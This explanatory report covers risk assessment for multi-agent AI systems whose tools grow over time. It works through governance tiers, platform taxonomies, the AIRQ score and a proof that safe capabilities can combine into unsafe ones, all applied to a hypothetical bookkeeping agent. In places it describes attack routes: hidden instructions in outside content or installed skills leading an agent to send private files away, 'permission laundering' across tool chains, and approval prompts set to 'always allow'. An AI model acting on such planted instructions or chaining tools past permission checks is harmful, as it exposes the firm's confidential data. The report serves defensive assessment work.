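# Assessing risk in multi-agent AI systems with open-ended tool composition

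## What are these systems, and what does assessing their risk involve?

An AI agent is a language model with surrounding software that lets it act. It plans a step, carries it out through a tool, observes the result and repeats. A multi-agent system contains two or more agents that can affect what the others do or know. When tool composition is open-ended, the agents choose as they run which tools to combine and in what order, from a set that can grow. Assessing the risk of such a system means working out how it could fail, how likely each failure is and how much harm would follow, and then deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

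A small firm might hand its bookkeeping to an accounts agent that starts with three tools: a file reader that opens invoices and ledgers in a shared folder, a mail tool that reads and sends messages from the accounts address, and a web client that fetches pages and submits forms. The firm might also let the agent install new abilities from a public registry and pass work to agents run by other companies, such as a tax-filing service's agent.

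### The parts of an agent

These systems are built around a large language model, a neural network trained on vast quantities of text to predict the next word. By itself, the model only produces output. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides the surrounding software into two parts. The harness runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions and the outcomes into new input, and it may stop at checkpoints for a person's approval. The scaffold gives the model access to particular tools, memory and services.

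Suppose the owner asks the accounts agent to check this month's invoices. The model's first output contains a request to the file reader. The harness runs the request and places the folder's contents in the model's input. One invoice does not match its purchase order, so the model's next output is a request to the mail tool, with a draft message to the supplier. The loop continues until the model's output marks the task as finished. Words like "plan" are shorthand here. Reid and colleagues use them for output that would count as planning if a person had produced it, without making any claim about the underlying mechanism.

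A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that reads a file, sends an email or runs code. The tool itself makes no decisions. *SoK*, a survey of agent skills (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes a tool as an atomic primitive with a fixed interface. A tool chain is a sequence of calls in which later calls can use the results of earlier ones, as when an email to a supplier quotes a figure from an invoice the agent has read.

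A skill is a larger thing, an installable package of instructions, and sometimes scripts, that gives an agent a new ability. Jiang and colleagues write it as a tuple, S = (C, π, T, R):

- C is the applicability condition, which takes the agent's observations and current goal and returns 1 if the skill fits the situation and 0 if it doesn't.
- π is the policy, the procedure itself. It maps observations and the history so far to the next action, or to another skill in the library.
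- T is the termination condition, which marks the point where the skill has finished, successfully or otherwise.
- R is the interface: a name, the parameters the skill accepts and what it returns.

An invoice-matching skill for the accounts agent would apply when the goal concerns supplier invoices, work through them one by one, stop when each has a match or a flag, and return a list of mismatches. Jiang and colleagues liken tools to system calls and skills to library routines. They distinguish skills from plans, which usually serve one session; memories, which record what happened; and prompt templates, which are fixed text with no conditions attached.

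Under this definition, π can select another skill, so the behaviour of one package may depend on which others are present. Because π can also consist entirely of written instructions, a package with no code can still change what the agent does. A search for malicious code would find nothing to examine in such a package.

A firm that wants a more capable accounts agent has good reason to install skills from elsewhere rather than rely only on those the agent writes for itself. Jiang and colleagues report that, on the SkillsBench benchmark, curated skills raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills the agents generated for themselves lowered them by 1.3 points.

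Agents often get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications with external systems. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), an application requests a server's current list of tools, the model selects a tool from that list, and the application sends the call to the server and returns the result to the model.

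### From one agent to several

An orchestration framework is software that creates agents, routes work between them and connects them to tools. In the simplest arrangement, which Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a central orchestrator breaks a job into sub-tasks, assigns them to specialised delegates and merges their results. The delegates generally don't see the whole job. Other arrangements have no central orchestrator. In a swarm, agents exchange messages in many directions while they work on one shared goal. In what Reid and colleagues call a distributed task force, each agent has its own ongoing duty, such as personnel or finance, and has to find the others when it needs them.

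Agents can form a system without exchanging messages. Two agents that read and write the same calendar or folder influence each other. They may be two running copies of a single design, since each copy has its own context and counts as a separate agent. What an organisation can do about a connection depends on where it leads. The organisation controls a link between two of its own agents, may have a contract covering a link to the tax service, and may have neither control nor a contract for a link to an unknown agent on the open web. Reid and colleagues base their governance tiers on this difference.

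A skill marketplace is a public registry from which users or agents install skills, tools or whole agents. An agent market is an environment in which agents with different owners buy, sell or negotiate with each other. The accounts agent uses a marketplace when it installs the invoice-matching skill, and it enters a market when it bargains with a supplier's sales agent over a late fee. A package from a marketplace can be defective or malicious, and once installed it runs inside the firm's own agent. The sales agent remains outside the firm's agent, but it works for the supplier, whose interests differ from the firm's.

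Reid and colleagues consulted companies including online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent startups for their 2026 account, which is a snapshot rather than a survey. They found that organisations had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose. Coding products were an exception, since they start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Customer-facing agents tended to have narrow duties, and where several worked in stages, they mostly handed a query over once, with its full context, instead of conversing. Open-ended designs appeared mainly among consumers, who can use systems such as OpenClaw and Hermes without asking a risk department. A small firm with an accounts agent is probably closer to those consumers than to a bank.

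### Fixed workflows and open-ended composition

Many products that contain a language model are not agents in this sense. Reid and colleagues use the term workflow for a pipeline whose steps a developer has written in advance. A bookkeeping workflow might read an invoice, use a model to extract the amount, compare it with the purchase order and queue any mismatch for a clerk. The model can still misread a figure, and the error can affect later steps. But the assessor can see every route the data may take, because the developer set them in advance.

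The accounts agent may do the same job with the same components and take a different route each time. It might read the invoice, look up the supplier's website, find a new address there and write to it. Three tools allow 3⁵ = 243 sequences of five calls, and six tools allow 6⁵ = 7,776. These counts leave out the content of each call, which accounts for most of the variety. Most of these sequences are pointless and the model would never produce them, but nobody has a list of the ones it would produce. That list would depend on the wording of the request and on whatever the agent read along the way.

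The flexibility is also why the firm pays for the system. An agent that can look up a changed address is more useful than a pipeline that stops when the address is wrong. Reid and colleagues observed the same trade-off among the companies they consulted, where tighter limits on an agent gave more control but made the agent less able to solve problems.

### Identification, analysis and evaluation

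Assessors take much of their vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's *Risk management* (2018), usually called ISO 31000, divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation. Treatment, which means choosing and using countermeasures, comes afterwards. The table below lists the questions and outputs that Reid and colleagues attached to the stages in 2025, and the last column applies them to the firm.

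| Stage | Question | Output | For the accounts agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | "What could happen?" | A set of salient failure modes | The agent mails the payroll file to an outsider |
| Analysis | "What can be measured about the impact and likelihood?" | Measurements, and methods for making them | How often this happens in trial runs, and whose data the file contains |
| Evaluation | "Is this risk acceptable or does it need treatment?" | Priorities among the risks and a judgement on each | Whether the owner can live with that frequency |

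A failure mode is a specific way in which a system can fail. A risk combines a failure mode with its probability and the severity of its consequences. A misdirected personnel file is the same failure mode in a firm of four people and in a hospital, but the risks are very different, and Reid and colleagues point out that a single failure mode can justify very different controls in two deployments. They also distinguish both terms from a risk factor, a condition that makes failure more likely without being a failure. The accounts agent's freedom to install skills unsupervised is a risk factor, and the firm could leave it in place for years without coming to harm.

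ISO defines risk more broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good effects as well as bad ones. It also allows likelihood to be expressed in words or numbers, which is useful in this field because dependable numbers are scarce.

The word "evaluation" often causes confusion. In ISO 31000, it means the decision at the end of an assessment, which depends on how much risk the organisation will bear. AI researchers usually mean a technical measurement of what a model can do, which is part of analysis under ISO 31000. A published experiment can show how often agents leak a file under given conditions, but not how much a leak would harm a particular firm. Reid and colleagues limited their 2025 guide to identification and analysis for that reason.

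### Rating, testing and certifying

Testing the accounts agent means running it on chosen tasks and recording what happens. The results are evidence about the version tested, on those tasks. Rating the agent means assigning a level to its risks, such as "high" or "moderate", which requires a judgement about severity that no test supplies. An assessor can rate a system without testing it, from its design and from experience with similar systems, but the rating will be weaker.

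Certification adds a third party and a set of requirements. Gaia-X's *Certification*, a glossary entry that follows ISO/IEC 17000:2020, defines it as third-party attestation about an object of conformity assessment. Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that something meets the requirements that apply to it. Gaia-X's *Attestation* defines attestation as a statement, based on a decision, that someone has shown that specified requirements are met. If the maker of the accounts agent issues that statement about its own product, it is called a declaration. Gaia-X adds that the assurance an attestation gives is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

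An accurate certificate can therefore give the owner little information. If the requirement is that the mail tool encrypts its messages, a certified agent may still send an encrypted payroll file to the wrong person. The firm also cannot obtain a certificate for following ISO 31000, because ISO offers that document as guidance and excludes its use for certification. ISO confirmed the 2018 text in 2023, and a third edition has reached the committee draft stage.

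### The system on Monday and the system on Friday

Suppose an assessor examines the accounts agent on Monday, when it has three tools, no skills and one outside partner. By Friday it may have other tools and partners, and the firm may not have decided on any of the changes.

Some changes to the available tools can come from the servers that supply them. The MCP specification permits a server's tool list to change over time and recommends that servers send a notice of the change, but only to applications that have subscribed to such notices. The list must not differ from one connection to the next, or change as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. Two users with the same permissions should therefore find the same tools at the same moment, which helps an assessor reproduce a result. These rules apply to many systems. Model Context Protocol (2026), the maintainers' announcement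 of the current version, reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits, though downloads don't show how many agents are in use.

The agent may make other changes itself, such as installing a skill on Wednesday because a task called for it. Some changes happen out of sight, as when the tax service replaces the model behind its agent and tells nobody. Reid and colleagues advised in 2025 that any agent needs re-testing after a software update, which is sound advice for the setting they had in mind, where one organisation controls all its agents. But the accounts agent could go from Monday to Friday without an update to its own software and still behave differently, because what it can call and whom it deals with have changed.

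The MCP specification recommends that a person be able to refuse any tool call, a safeguard that doesn't depend on the system staying the same. This helps with a single bad call but less with a chain of calls, because the owner who approves an outgoing email may not know which files and web pages the agent read before writing it.

So the assessor has to decide what the assessment covers. It could cover Monday's exact configuration, with every version recorded, but it would then lapse at the first change. It could try to cover every configuration the agent might reach, but nobody can list them all when the marketplace is open. Or it could cover the firm's rules for admitting new tools and partners. Those rules are much easier to examine, but they don't determine what the agent will do with a tool once it has been admitted.

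## How do evaluators rate the risk of such systems today?

Evaluators can choose from several established methods, most of them published in 2026, that rate different things. Some classify a deployment, including the firm that runs the agent and the parties it deals with. Others rate a software platform, a way of packaging skills, or a product in its default settings. The result may be a category, a severity label or a number with two decimal places, but a more precise result doesn't indicate better evidence.

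### Rating a deployment by its governance

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three governance tiers according to the rules that interacting agents share. The least governed interaction determines the deployment's tier. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, as when a coding assistant starts worker agents on a private codebase. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, which they can negotiate or accept from a platform. An example is a purchasing agent that bargains with a supplier's agent under a standing agreement. In an open environment, agents interact over public infrastructure with no common authority, so any rules they share come from voluntary standards.

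Each tier has a table that lists risk factors, when each one applies, and which failure modes it makes more likely.

| Tier | Who can apply controls | New risk factors | One of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | The deploying organisation | 10 | Agents hand work over in free text, which the receiver can misread |
| Federated | The organisation and the shared framework | 9 | An agent can add tools or channels at run time that the agreed rules don't cover |
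| Open | The organisation and collective action | 6 | Nobody can establish a counterparty's incentives in advance |

Factors carry over from one tier to the next, so an assessor of an open deployment has 25 factors to consider. Reid and colleagues call the list selective and do not assign probabilities or severities to the factors.

Reid and colleagues explain that a tier depends on how much governance the agents share, not on their task or scale, so it does not measure the level of risk. A hospital's drug-ordering agents may all be under singular governance and still be far more dangerous than a price-comparison agent on the open web. The tier gives the assessor a starting list of failure modes and indicates who could address each.

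Reid and colleagues warn that an organisation may wrongly class a system as singular because it assumes it is dealing with people, when a customer or supplier is using an agent. The accounts agent's mailbox has this problem, since the owner may never learn which supplier emails an agent wrote.

### Rating a platform by its design

*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) classifies platforms for building or running agents along six axes, which give the paper its acronym. Each axis has four or five categories. The paper's main case is OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that runs as a long-lived process on the user's machine and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp.

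| Axis | Categories | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Single process, visual workflow, code library, graph runtime, event-driven multi-agent | A1: single process |
| Security posture | Minimal, reactive, framework-level, enterprise-grade | S2: patches and approval prompts |
| Tool integration | Fixed at set-up, marketplace, MCP, large connector library | T2: marketplace |
| Execution | Single-agent loop, multi-agent conversation, stateful graph, event-driven pipeline | E1: single-agent loop |
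| Level of autonomy | Five levels, from instruction for every action to no oversight | L2 by design, often L4 in use |
| Deployment | User's device, own server, vendor's cloud, embedded in an application | D1: user's device |

The autonomy entry shows that a deployment can be much more autonomous than its platform was designed to be. OpenClaw is designed to have a person approve each action, which is L2. But many users choose "allow always", and it then carries out whole tasks by itself, which is L4. Two firms running identical software could therefore be at L2 and L4.

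Li and colleagues assign the categories from documentation, code repositories and reported features. For OpenClaw, they also used assessments by five companies, including Microsoft and CrowdStrike. They concluded that its main weaknesses come from basic design decisions, such as giving one process broad access to the machine and storing credentials in plain text. Patches alone would not remove these weaknesses. If they are right, every firm that runs OpenClaw has these weaknesses, and an assessor can list them before examining the firm.

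Some of the broader findings rest on very little evidence. Li and colleagues cite as support for the scheme that eight platforms received eight different profiles, but the axes allow 6,400 combinations, so a match would have been more surprising. They also report that local platforms tend to have weaker security than server-based ones, and that no platform combines local deployment with enterprise-grade security, but OpenClaw is the only local platform among the eight.

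### Severity labels and numerical scores

Jiang and colleagues assign severity labels to seven design patterns for skills, based on judgement rather than calculation. They rate only marketplace distribution "Critical", because of malicious packages and tampered versions. They rate skills made of code, self-growing skill libraries, and skills that write other skills "High", and the other three patterns "Medium". By this scale, the accounts agent would run a greater risk by downloading an invoice-matching skill than by writing one, although the survey's benchmark evidence favours curated skills for completing tasks.

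The Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, begins with ten core risks in descending order of expert-assessed severity. Tool misuse comes first, followed by access control violations and cascading failures, with supply-chain risk in eighth place. The scoring method takes its baseline from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard way of rating individual software flaws, and adjusts it with ten factors that can amplify a flaw's effect in an agent. Huang (2026) announced the current version in March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

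Other documents in this area give guidance but no risk ratings. Reid and colleagues list Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) among the guidance for organisations that run single agents.

The most fully worked-out public score is AIRQ, short for AI Risk Quadrant. Adversa AI's *AIRQ* (2026), a press release, reports results for 100 agents in ten categories. Adversa AI leads the project and sells security testing and runtime protection for agents. The method is open, and Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* sets out three measures:

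- Attack Surface (A, from 1 to 10) covers how easily someone could compromise the agent. A rater gives ten factors 0 to 4 points each, then adds up to 2 points where published evidence shows an attack on that particular agent, with a ceiling of 5 per factor. The weights run from 7% for output processing to 15% for tool execution.
- Blast Radius (B, from 1 to 10) covers the damage a compromised agent could do. Its six factors are code execution, file access, network access, credentials, autonomous action and the ability to deploy software.
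- Defense Controls (D, from 0 to 15) is the sum of five factors, worth up to 3 points each: input filtering, isolation, approval of actions, output filtering and monitoring.

The composite score is

AIRQ = B × (A·D/7 + 5) / (A + 5).

When D is 7, the fraction equals 1 and the score is B. When D is below 7, a larger attack surface lowers the score, and when D is above 7, it raises the score. A high score is meant to be good because it represents how much capability an organisation can responsibly take on. Scores under 3 are rated "Critical Risk", 3 to 4 "High", 4 to 5 "Medium", 5 to 6 "Low", and 6 or above "Minimal".

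An agent that takes in outside content, can read private data and can send data out also receives an Attack Surface of at least 4.8, however low its weighted total. Security researchers call this the "lethal trifecta", because an instruction hidden in the outside content could cause the agent to send the private data away. Adversa AI found this combination in the default settings of 98% of the agents. Only 11% qualified as "Fortified Leaders", which have an Attack Surface of at least 5 and a defence score of at least 7.

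### The accounts agent before and after one skill

Suppose a rater scores the accounts agent on Monday, before it has any skills. For Attack Surface, the rater gives 3 points each for external data and output processing, 1 for configuration, 0 for memory (the agent has none that persists), and 2 for each of the other six factors. Nobody has published research on this agent, so it gets no evidence points. For Blast Radius, the rater gives 1 for read-only file access, 3 for network access, 2 for credentials, 3 for autonomous action, and 0 each for code execution and deployment. The rater gives each defence 1 point, except output filtering, which gets 0.

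On Wednesday the agent installs the invoice-matching skill. If the skill contains only written instructions, the rater raises the configuration score from 1 to 3 to reflect the new outside dependency. Another version includes a script and needs a shell, a command line that lets the agent run any program its user could run. For that version, the rater also raises tool execution from 2 to 3 and code execution from 0 to 3.

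| | Before | With the text-only skill | With the skill that needs a shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Surface, weighted total | 3.86 | 4.18 | 4.48 |
| Attack Surface, after the floor | 4.80 | 4.80 | 4.80 |
| Blast Radius | 3.75 | 3.75 | 5.25 |
| Defense Controls | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| AIRQ score | 2.96 | 2.96 | 4.15 |
| AIRQ band | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| Governance tier | Federated | Federated | Federated |

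Adding the text-only skill doesn't change the score. It raises the weighted total, but the agent already had all three parts of the trifecta, so the score stays at the floor. Even without the floor, the increase would only reflect the new outside dependency. A harmless skill would add as many points as one with a hidden instruction to copy invoices to a stranger.

Adding the shell lets the agent do much more damage with the same defences, yet its rating improves from "Critical Risk" to "Medium Risk". This happens because the formula multiplies everything else by Blast Radius, so at any fixed attack surface and defence, more potential for damage improves the score. Adversa AI says the score penalises capability that lacks matching defence, but the formula does this only through the attack surface. The separate Blast Radius figure correctly reflects the added danger, rising from the "Medium"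 band to "High". An assessor would do better to read the three measures and ignore the composite.

The quadrant label adds to the confusion. The agent was in the "Critical" band on Monday, but with an Attack Surface below 5 and a defence score below 7, it counts as a "Humble Provider", which Adversa AI describes as the "lowest risk posture by construction".

Under the governance tiers, the agent starts as federated if the firm has a contract with the tax service and no supplier is using an agent. The skill adds no counterparty, so the tier doesn't change. If the skill included instructions to consult an unknown pricing agent in a public registry, the deployment would become open. The risk-factor table has a relevant entry, the ability to add tools and channels at run time, but it already applied on Monday because the agent was free to install skills, so Wednesday's installation doesn't change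 it.

An ASTELD profile would not change either. If the firm had built its agent on OpenClaw, the profile would already have included a marketplace before the first download. Jiang and colleagues' four trust tiers are more relevant because they apply to individual skills. Depending on the tier, the agent may see only a skill's description, load its instructions, act under supervision, or act alone. The text-only skill seems to belong in the second tier. However, Jiang and colleagues add that loaded instructions can prompt tool calls through the agent's ordinary loop unless the software separates reading from acting. The accounts agent has no such separation, so permission to read the skill may amount to permission to act on it.

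### What the ratings rest on

Developers publish little that evaluators could use. The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 deployed agents, found agent-specific safety documents for only 4 of them. It found no disclosed internal safety test results for 25 and no third-party test data for 23. Adversa AI reports that 83% of vendors' security claims can't be independently verified.

In AIRQ, missing evidence makes an agent's defences look weaker but its attack surface look smaller. A defensive control can earn 3 points if the public can verify it, 2 if the vendor has documented it in technical detail, 1 if a rater can only infer it from the architecture, and 0 otherwise. This is sensible, because a vendor gains nothing by keeping quiet. For attack surface, evidence can only add points, so an agent that researchers have never examined may look safer than a popular one they have spent months attacking.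 Factor scores are also capped at 5, so if a factor already has 4 points, a laboratory demonstration and a real incident give the same result.

The scores are based on documented defaults, which makes products comparable, but a firm's actual setup may differ. An owner who turns on optional isolation gets no credit for it. Scoring is stricter for approval settings that users can bypass. A product with a button to "always allow" an action can earn at most 1 point on the approval factor, a rule that would apply to the OpenClaw habit Li and colleagues noted.

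Adversa AI also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since a finding that nearly every agent is exposed helps it sell protection. Adversa AI's *Authors & Contributors* calls the project "vendor-neutral", though the contributors at the top of its list work for the company. People from other organisations contributed to the project and reviewed it, and anyone can repeat the arithmetic with the published rubric. The choice of factors, weights and thresholds is harder to check, because nothing outside the framework shows what they should be.

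The evidence elsewhere is also uneven. Jiang and colleagues support their "Critical" label with a documented campaign that placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in OpenClaw's marketplace, which is good reason to worry about marketplaces. But they also cite 36.8% first as the share of published skills with at least one security flaw and later as the share that are malicious. These are very different claims, since a careless author can leave a flaw without meaning any harm. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that data on real agent failures are scarce, partly because companies have reputational reasons not to report them. Their concern that agents could capture the shared infrastructure of an open environment is theoretical, since nobody has yet seen it happen at scale.

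### Agreement between raters, and with later events

Two competent raters could easily disagree about the accounts agent, because one point is often the difference between "moderate exposure with some mitigations" and "significant exposure". If a second rater gave one point more on each of the nine Attack Surface factors that apply on Monday, the total would rise from 3.86 to 5.66. The agent's label would then change from "Humble Provider" to "Exposed Giant", which AIRQ uses for a large attack surface with weak defences.

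When a score falls within 0.3 of a quadrant boundary, Adversa AI has a reviewer write a note that does not change the score. Every agent at the 4.8 floor is within that distance of the boundary at 5.

Raters can also disagree about governance tiers. The definition concerns interacting agents, so the accounts agent remains federated after it downloads a skill. But Reid and colleagues discuss malicious marketplace skills in their chapter on open environments, so another rater might reasonably classify the agent as open. That would add six risk factors to the assessment and a default of distrust towards every counterparty.

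Li and colleagues tested whether ASTELD separates platforms, reveals patterns across the axes and helps to explain how OpenClaw's derivatives differ from it. None of these tests shows whether independent raters would assign the same categories. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, comes closer to addressing consistency in its *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026), which derives scores for models, MCP servers and agents from structured attacks. Scanning tools that implement RiskRubric must keep the raw results and disclose when they score their own operator's products. They must also give reasonably stable scores when they re-test the same target, which is useful but doesn't rule out a tool making the same mistake each time.

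Whole rating schemes also differ in their rankings. Jiang and colleagues rank marketplace distribution above every other pattern, while OWASP's experts rank supply-chain risk eighth out of ten. These rankings don't flatly contradict each other, because the lists contain different kinds of item and OWASP acknowledges that its risks overlap. But a firm with little time would address different risks first depending on which list it had read.

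Scales of this kind have another weakness, which OWASP notes in a caveat about ordinal and interval scales. On an ordinal scale, 3 is worse than 2, but the step from 2 to 3 need not equal the step from 0 to 1. A weighted sum treats these steps as equal. AIRQ rounds the result to two decimal places, which suggests a precision the inputs don't have.

The strongest evidence for a rating would be success in predicting incidents. No one appears to have published a comparison of any of these scores with incidents that occurred after the scoring. AIRQ already uses past incidents as inputs, so they can't test its predictions. Adversa AI describes a validation of the evidence points in which a factor with a known exploit scores higher than a similar factor without one, but the scoring rule guarantees that result.

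Li and colleagues come closest to making a prediction. They argue that developers who build derivatives of OpenClaw will change it where ASTELD shows it to be most constrained, and they report that changes among more than 50 derivatives concentrate on security, execution and deployment. Their table of eleven derivatives gives weaker support, because it shows three changes of category in security, two in execution and one in deployment, but also three in architecture, an axis they leave out of the pattern. The prediction is also about what developers build and has no direct bearing on who comes to harm.

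A proper check would record the scores on a given date and count incidents over the following year. It would have to adjust for the number of installations, because a widely used agent will have more incidents than an obscure one of the same quality, and more people looking for them.

### What a rough rating is good for

These schemes' developers mostly claim less for them than the numbers suggest. Reid and colleagues call their framework a "triage and decision instrument". Adversa AI describes an agent's place in the quadrant as "a starting point for a risk conversation, not a verdict". A firm with thirty agents and one security specialist has to choose which agent to assess first, and without a rating it would probably choose the one that drew the most recent complaint.

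The Cloud Security Alliance has a capability-based score, whose published examples run from 1 for a simple content helper to 48 for an agent that can change access rules in a live system. Organisations use it to decide how many controls to apply, with fewer for low-risk pilots and nearly the full set for high-risk systems. The ratings can be quite inaccurate and still be useful for this purpose, because raters may disagree over whether an agent deserves 20 or 24 but are unlikely to confuse the content helper with the agent that can change access rules.

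The defence is convincing where the differences are large. It also holds in one respect for the accounts agent, because the factor scores suggest a sensible place to start even if one doubts the composite. The agent reads messages from strangers, has access to the firm's files and can send mail without a person's approval. The owner could immediately require approval for messages to new addresses, without first settling whether the Attack Surface is 4.8 or 5.7.

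This argument is a much weaker defence of using scores to decide when to review an agent again. The changes between Monday and Friday are small and frequent. In the worked example, one left the score unchanged and another improved it. An owner who reviewed the agent only when its rating got worse would have installed either version of the skill without reading it.

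## Why can safe parts make an unsafe whole?

Two packages that are harmless separately can do harm together. An owner who read every skill before installing it would be safer than one who relied on a rating, but would still be judging packages one at a time. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that checks on separate parts cannot guarantee the safety of the combination. The proof needs only three elements and one rule, so the result depends mostly on the definitions.

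### Reading, sending and disclosing

Spera describes a system by its capabilities and by rules under which some capabilities together yield others. These form a capability hypergraph, H = (V, 𝓕), where V is a finite set of capabilities and each rule in 𝓕 is a pair (S, T). A system that has every capability in S gains every capability in T. Using a capability never removes it.

The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is everything the system can reach from A. To compute it, one starts with A, fires every rule whose conditions hold, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears:

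C₀ = A, and Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ together with T for every rule (S, T) where S ⊆ Cᵢ.

The assessor also chooses a forbidden set F. A set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains nothing from F.

For the accounts agent, let r be reading confidential files, s sending data out of the firm, and d disclosing a confidential file to an outsider. The only rule is ({r, s}, {d}), and F = {d}.

| Starting set | Closure | Safe? |
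|---|---|---|
| {r} | {r} | Yes |
| {s} | {s} | Yes |
| {r, s} | {r, s, d} | No |

An agent that can read the payroll file but can't send anything out cannot disclose it, and neither can an agent that can send mail but can't read confidential files. An agent with both abilities can disclose it, and so can two agents that have one ability each and work together. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, call the case where one agent chains the tools "permission laundering", because the agent passes every per-tool permission check.

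The theorem is that some safe sets have an unsafe union. Many others have a safe one. For example, if the firm adds a currency converter to an agent that can only read files, and no rule leads from the two to anything forbidden, the combination is as safe as its parts. So the theorem rules out a general guarantee that safe sets stay safe when combined, but it isn't by itself a reason to think a particular system is unsafe.

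An "unsafe" result means that an agent could cause harm, but the closure doesn't indicate how likely that is. The accounts agent had a file reader and a mail tool on Monday, so disclosure was in its closure before it installed any skill. The same is true of almost any useful office agent. To tell one office agent from another, an assessor will need finer capabilities, such as sending to known suppliers and sending to new addresses. The assessor also can't model a safeguard such as the owner's approval by adding it to the agent's list of capabilities, because an extra capability can never shrink the closure. Approval has to go into the rule for disclosure, as a third condition that the agent cannot meet alone.

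### Why single links are not enough

Many dependency diagrams are ordinary graphs, in which an arrow from capability u to capability v means that u alone is enough for v. Every path in such a graph starts at a single capability, so anything reachable from two sets of capabilities together is already reachable from at least one of them. If neither reading nor sending leads to disclosure in the graph, then having both doesn't lead to it either.

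An assessor could add an arrow from r to d or from s to d, but the first would treat every agent that reads files as a discloser, and the second would do the same for every agent that sends mail. Spera acknowledges that one can add a node for "r and s" that switches on only when both inputs are present. But this node just restates the joint rule and isn't something the agent can do.

Testing tools in pairs would catch the example above, but a harm can require three capabilities. Suppose the payroll file is encrypted, so that to disclose its contents the agent must be able to open the file, search old mail for the password and send a message out. Pairwise tests would miss this risk because any two of these capabilities are safe without the third. Thirty capabilities make 435 pairs, 4,060 triples and 27,405 sets of four, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical as the sets get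 larger.

### What is quick to compute

If someone has written down the rules, the assessor can skip those combinations and compute one closure for the whole installed set. Spera's algorithm counts the missing conditions for each rule and lowers the count whenever the system gains one. With n capabilities, m rules and at most k conditions per rule, the running time grows in proportion to n + mk. A system with 1,000 capabilities and 10,000 rules of up to five conditions would need about 51,000 basic steps, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

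Checking a proposed change is no harder. One adds the new rule or capability, recomputes the closure and looks for anything forbidden. A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), shows that the model is equivalent to a simple rule language from database research, so existing database methods can be used to update an earlier result instead of starting again. The owner could therefore, in principle, run the check every time the agent asked to install a skill.

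A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set that becomes safe when any one member is removed, as {r, s} does. Spera also claims that deciding whether a given set is minimal unsafe is coNP-complete, which would mean that no known algorithm is fast on every input. The follow-up repeats this claim, but it appears to be wrong as stated, because the fast algorithm can test a set B by computing the closure of B and then the closure of B without each member in turn. That takes |B| + 1 runs, or three for {r, s}.

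Listing every minimal unsafe set can take a great deal of computation, however. If disclosure had 20 requirements and the agent could meet each in two ways, there would be at least 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 such sets. This is a problem for Spera's proposal to compute the whole list in advance and compare any new group of agents with it, but not for an owner who has one installed set to check.

Another of the paper's theorems conflicts with its main example. Spera claims that the closure gain is submodular, which means a capability never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. But s adds one element to the empty set (itself) and two to {r} (itself and disclosure). The guarantees that Spera derives from submodularity, including one about choosing new capabilities greedily, therefore lack support. The central theorem doesn't depend on either claim, and anyone can check it by hand. The supporting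 results still need checking, particularly because Spera works for a company, Minerva CQ, and describes the methods as covered by a provisional patent.

### How common joint dependencies are

The theorem's practical importance depends on how often agents need several things at once. Spera looked for these joint dependencies in 900 trajectories (records of the tool calls made for a task) from two public benchmarks and found them in 383, or 42.6%. They appeared in 47.4% of the 500 trajectories from ToolBench G3 and 36.5% of the 400 from TaskBench.

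The TaskBench figure is more reliable because people verified that benchmark's labels for which steps depend on which. For ToolBench, a program inferred the dependencies. Two people labelled 50 of those records by hand and agreed well (0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but Spera accepts that the program could still count too many or too few dependencies. One team processed both benchmarks with the same software. Results for two other benchmarks, meant as an independent check, were pending when the paper appeared.

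The 42.6% figure shows that diagrams with single links would misrepresent a large share of ordinary tasks. It doesn't measure danger, because a joint dependency can be harmless. For example, a travel agent has a joint dependency if it needs both a price and a visa check before it books a flight. Measuring how often joint dependencies end in harm requires attack experiments.

### An old problem with a new set of rules

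Spera concedes that others already knew safe parts can make an unsafe whole, and claims only to have given the phenomenon a precise form for AI agents. Logicians had seen it in systems of if-then rules, and security researchers have studied for decades how combined permissions let an attacker do more than any single permission would. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026), which applies Spera's framework to installed sets of skills, also cites an older result by McCullough on non-interference, the property that secret activity has no visible effect on public output. McCullough showed that two systems can each have this property but lose it when connected.

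Accredited computer networks had a similar problem. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) covers networks whose computers are each approved for certain kinds of data and users. Suppose one machine is trusted to separate top-secret from secret data, and another to separate secret from confidential. An attacker who defeats both can move top-secret data to users cleared only for confidential data, without defeating any machine rated to separate those two levels. For a fixed number of data classes, the paper's fastest algorithm finds such paths in time proportional to the number of computers and links.

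That algorithm needs a complete map of the network, and Spera's needs a complete list of rules. A network administrator can usually produce the map, but it is much less clear who would write the rules for the accounts agent. The rule that reading plus sending gives disclosure is obvious, but the effect of a text-only skill depends on what the model does with the text. Spera leaves learning the rules from logs as an open problem, and logs contain only combinations that have already occurred. Missing rules are harder to catch than superfluous ones, which cause false alarms that somebody will probably investigate. A missing rule makes the closure too small, so an unsafe set passes as safe and nobody has a reason to look again.

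### When new subjects can appear

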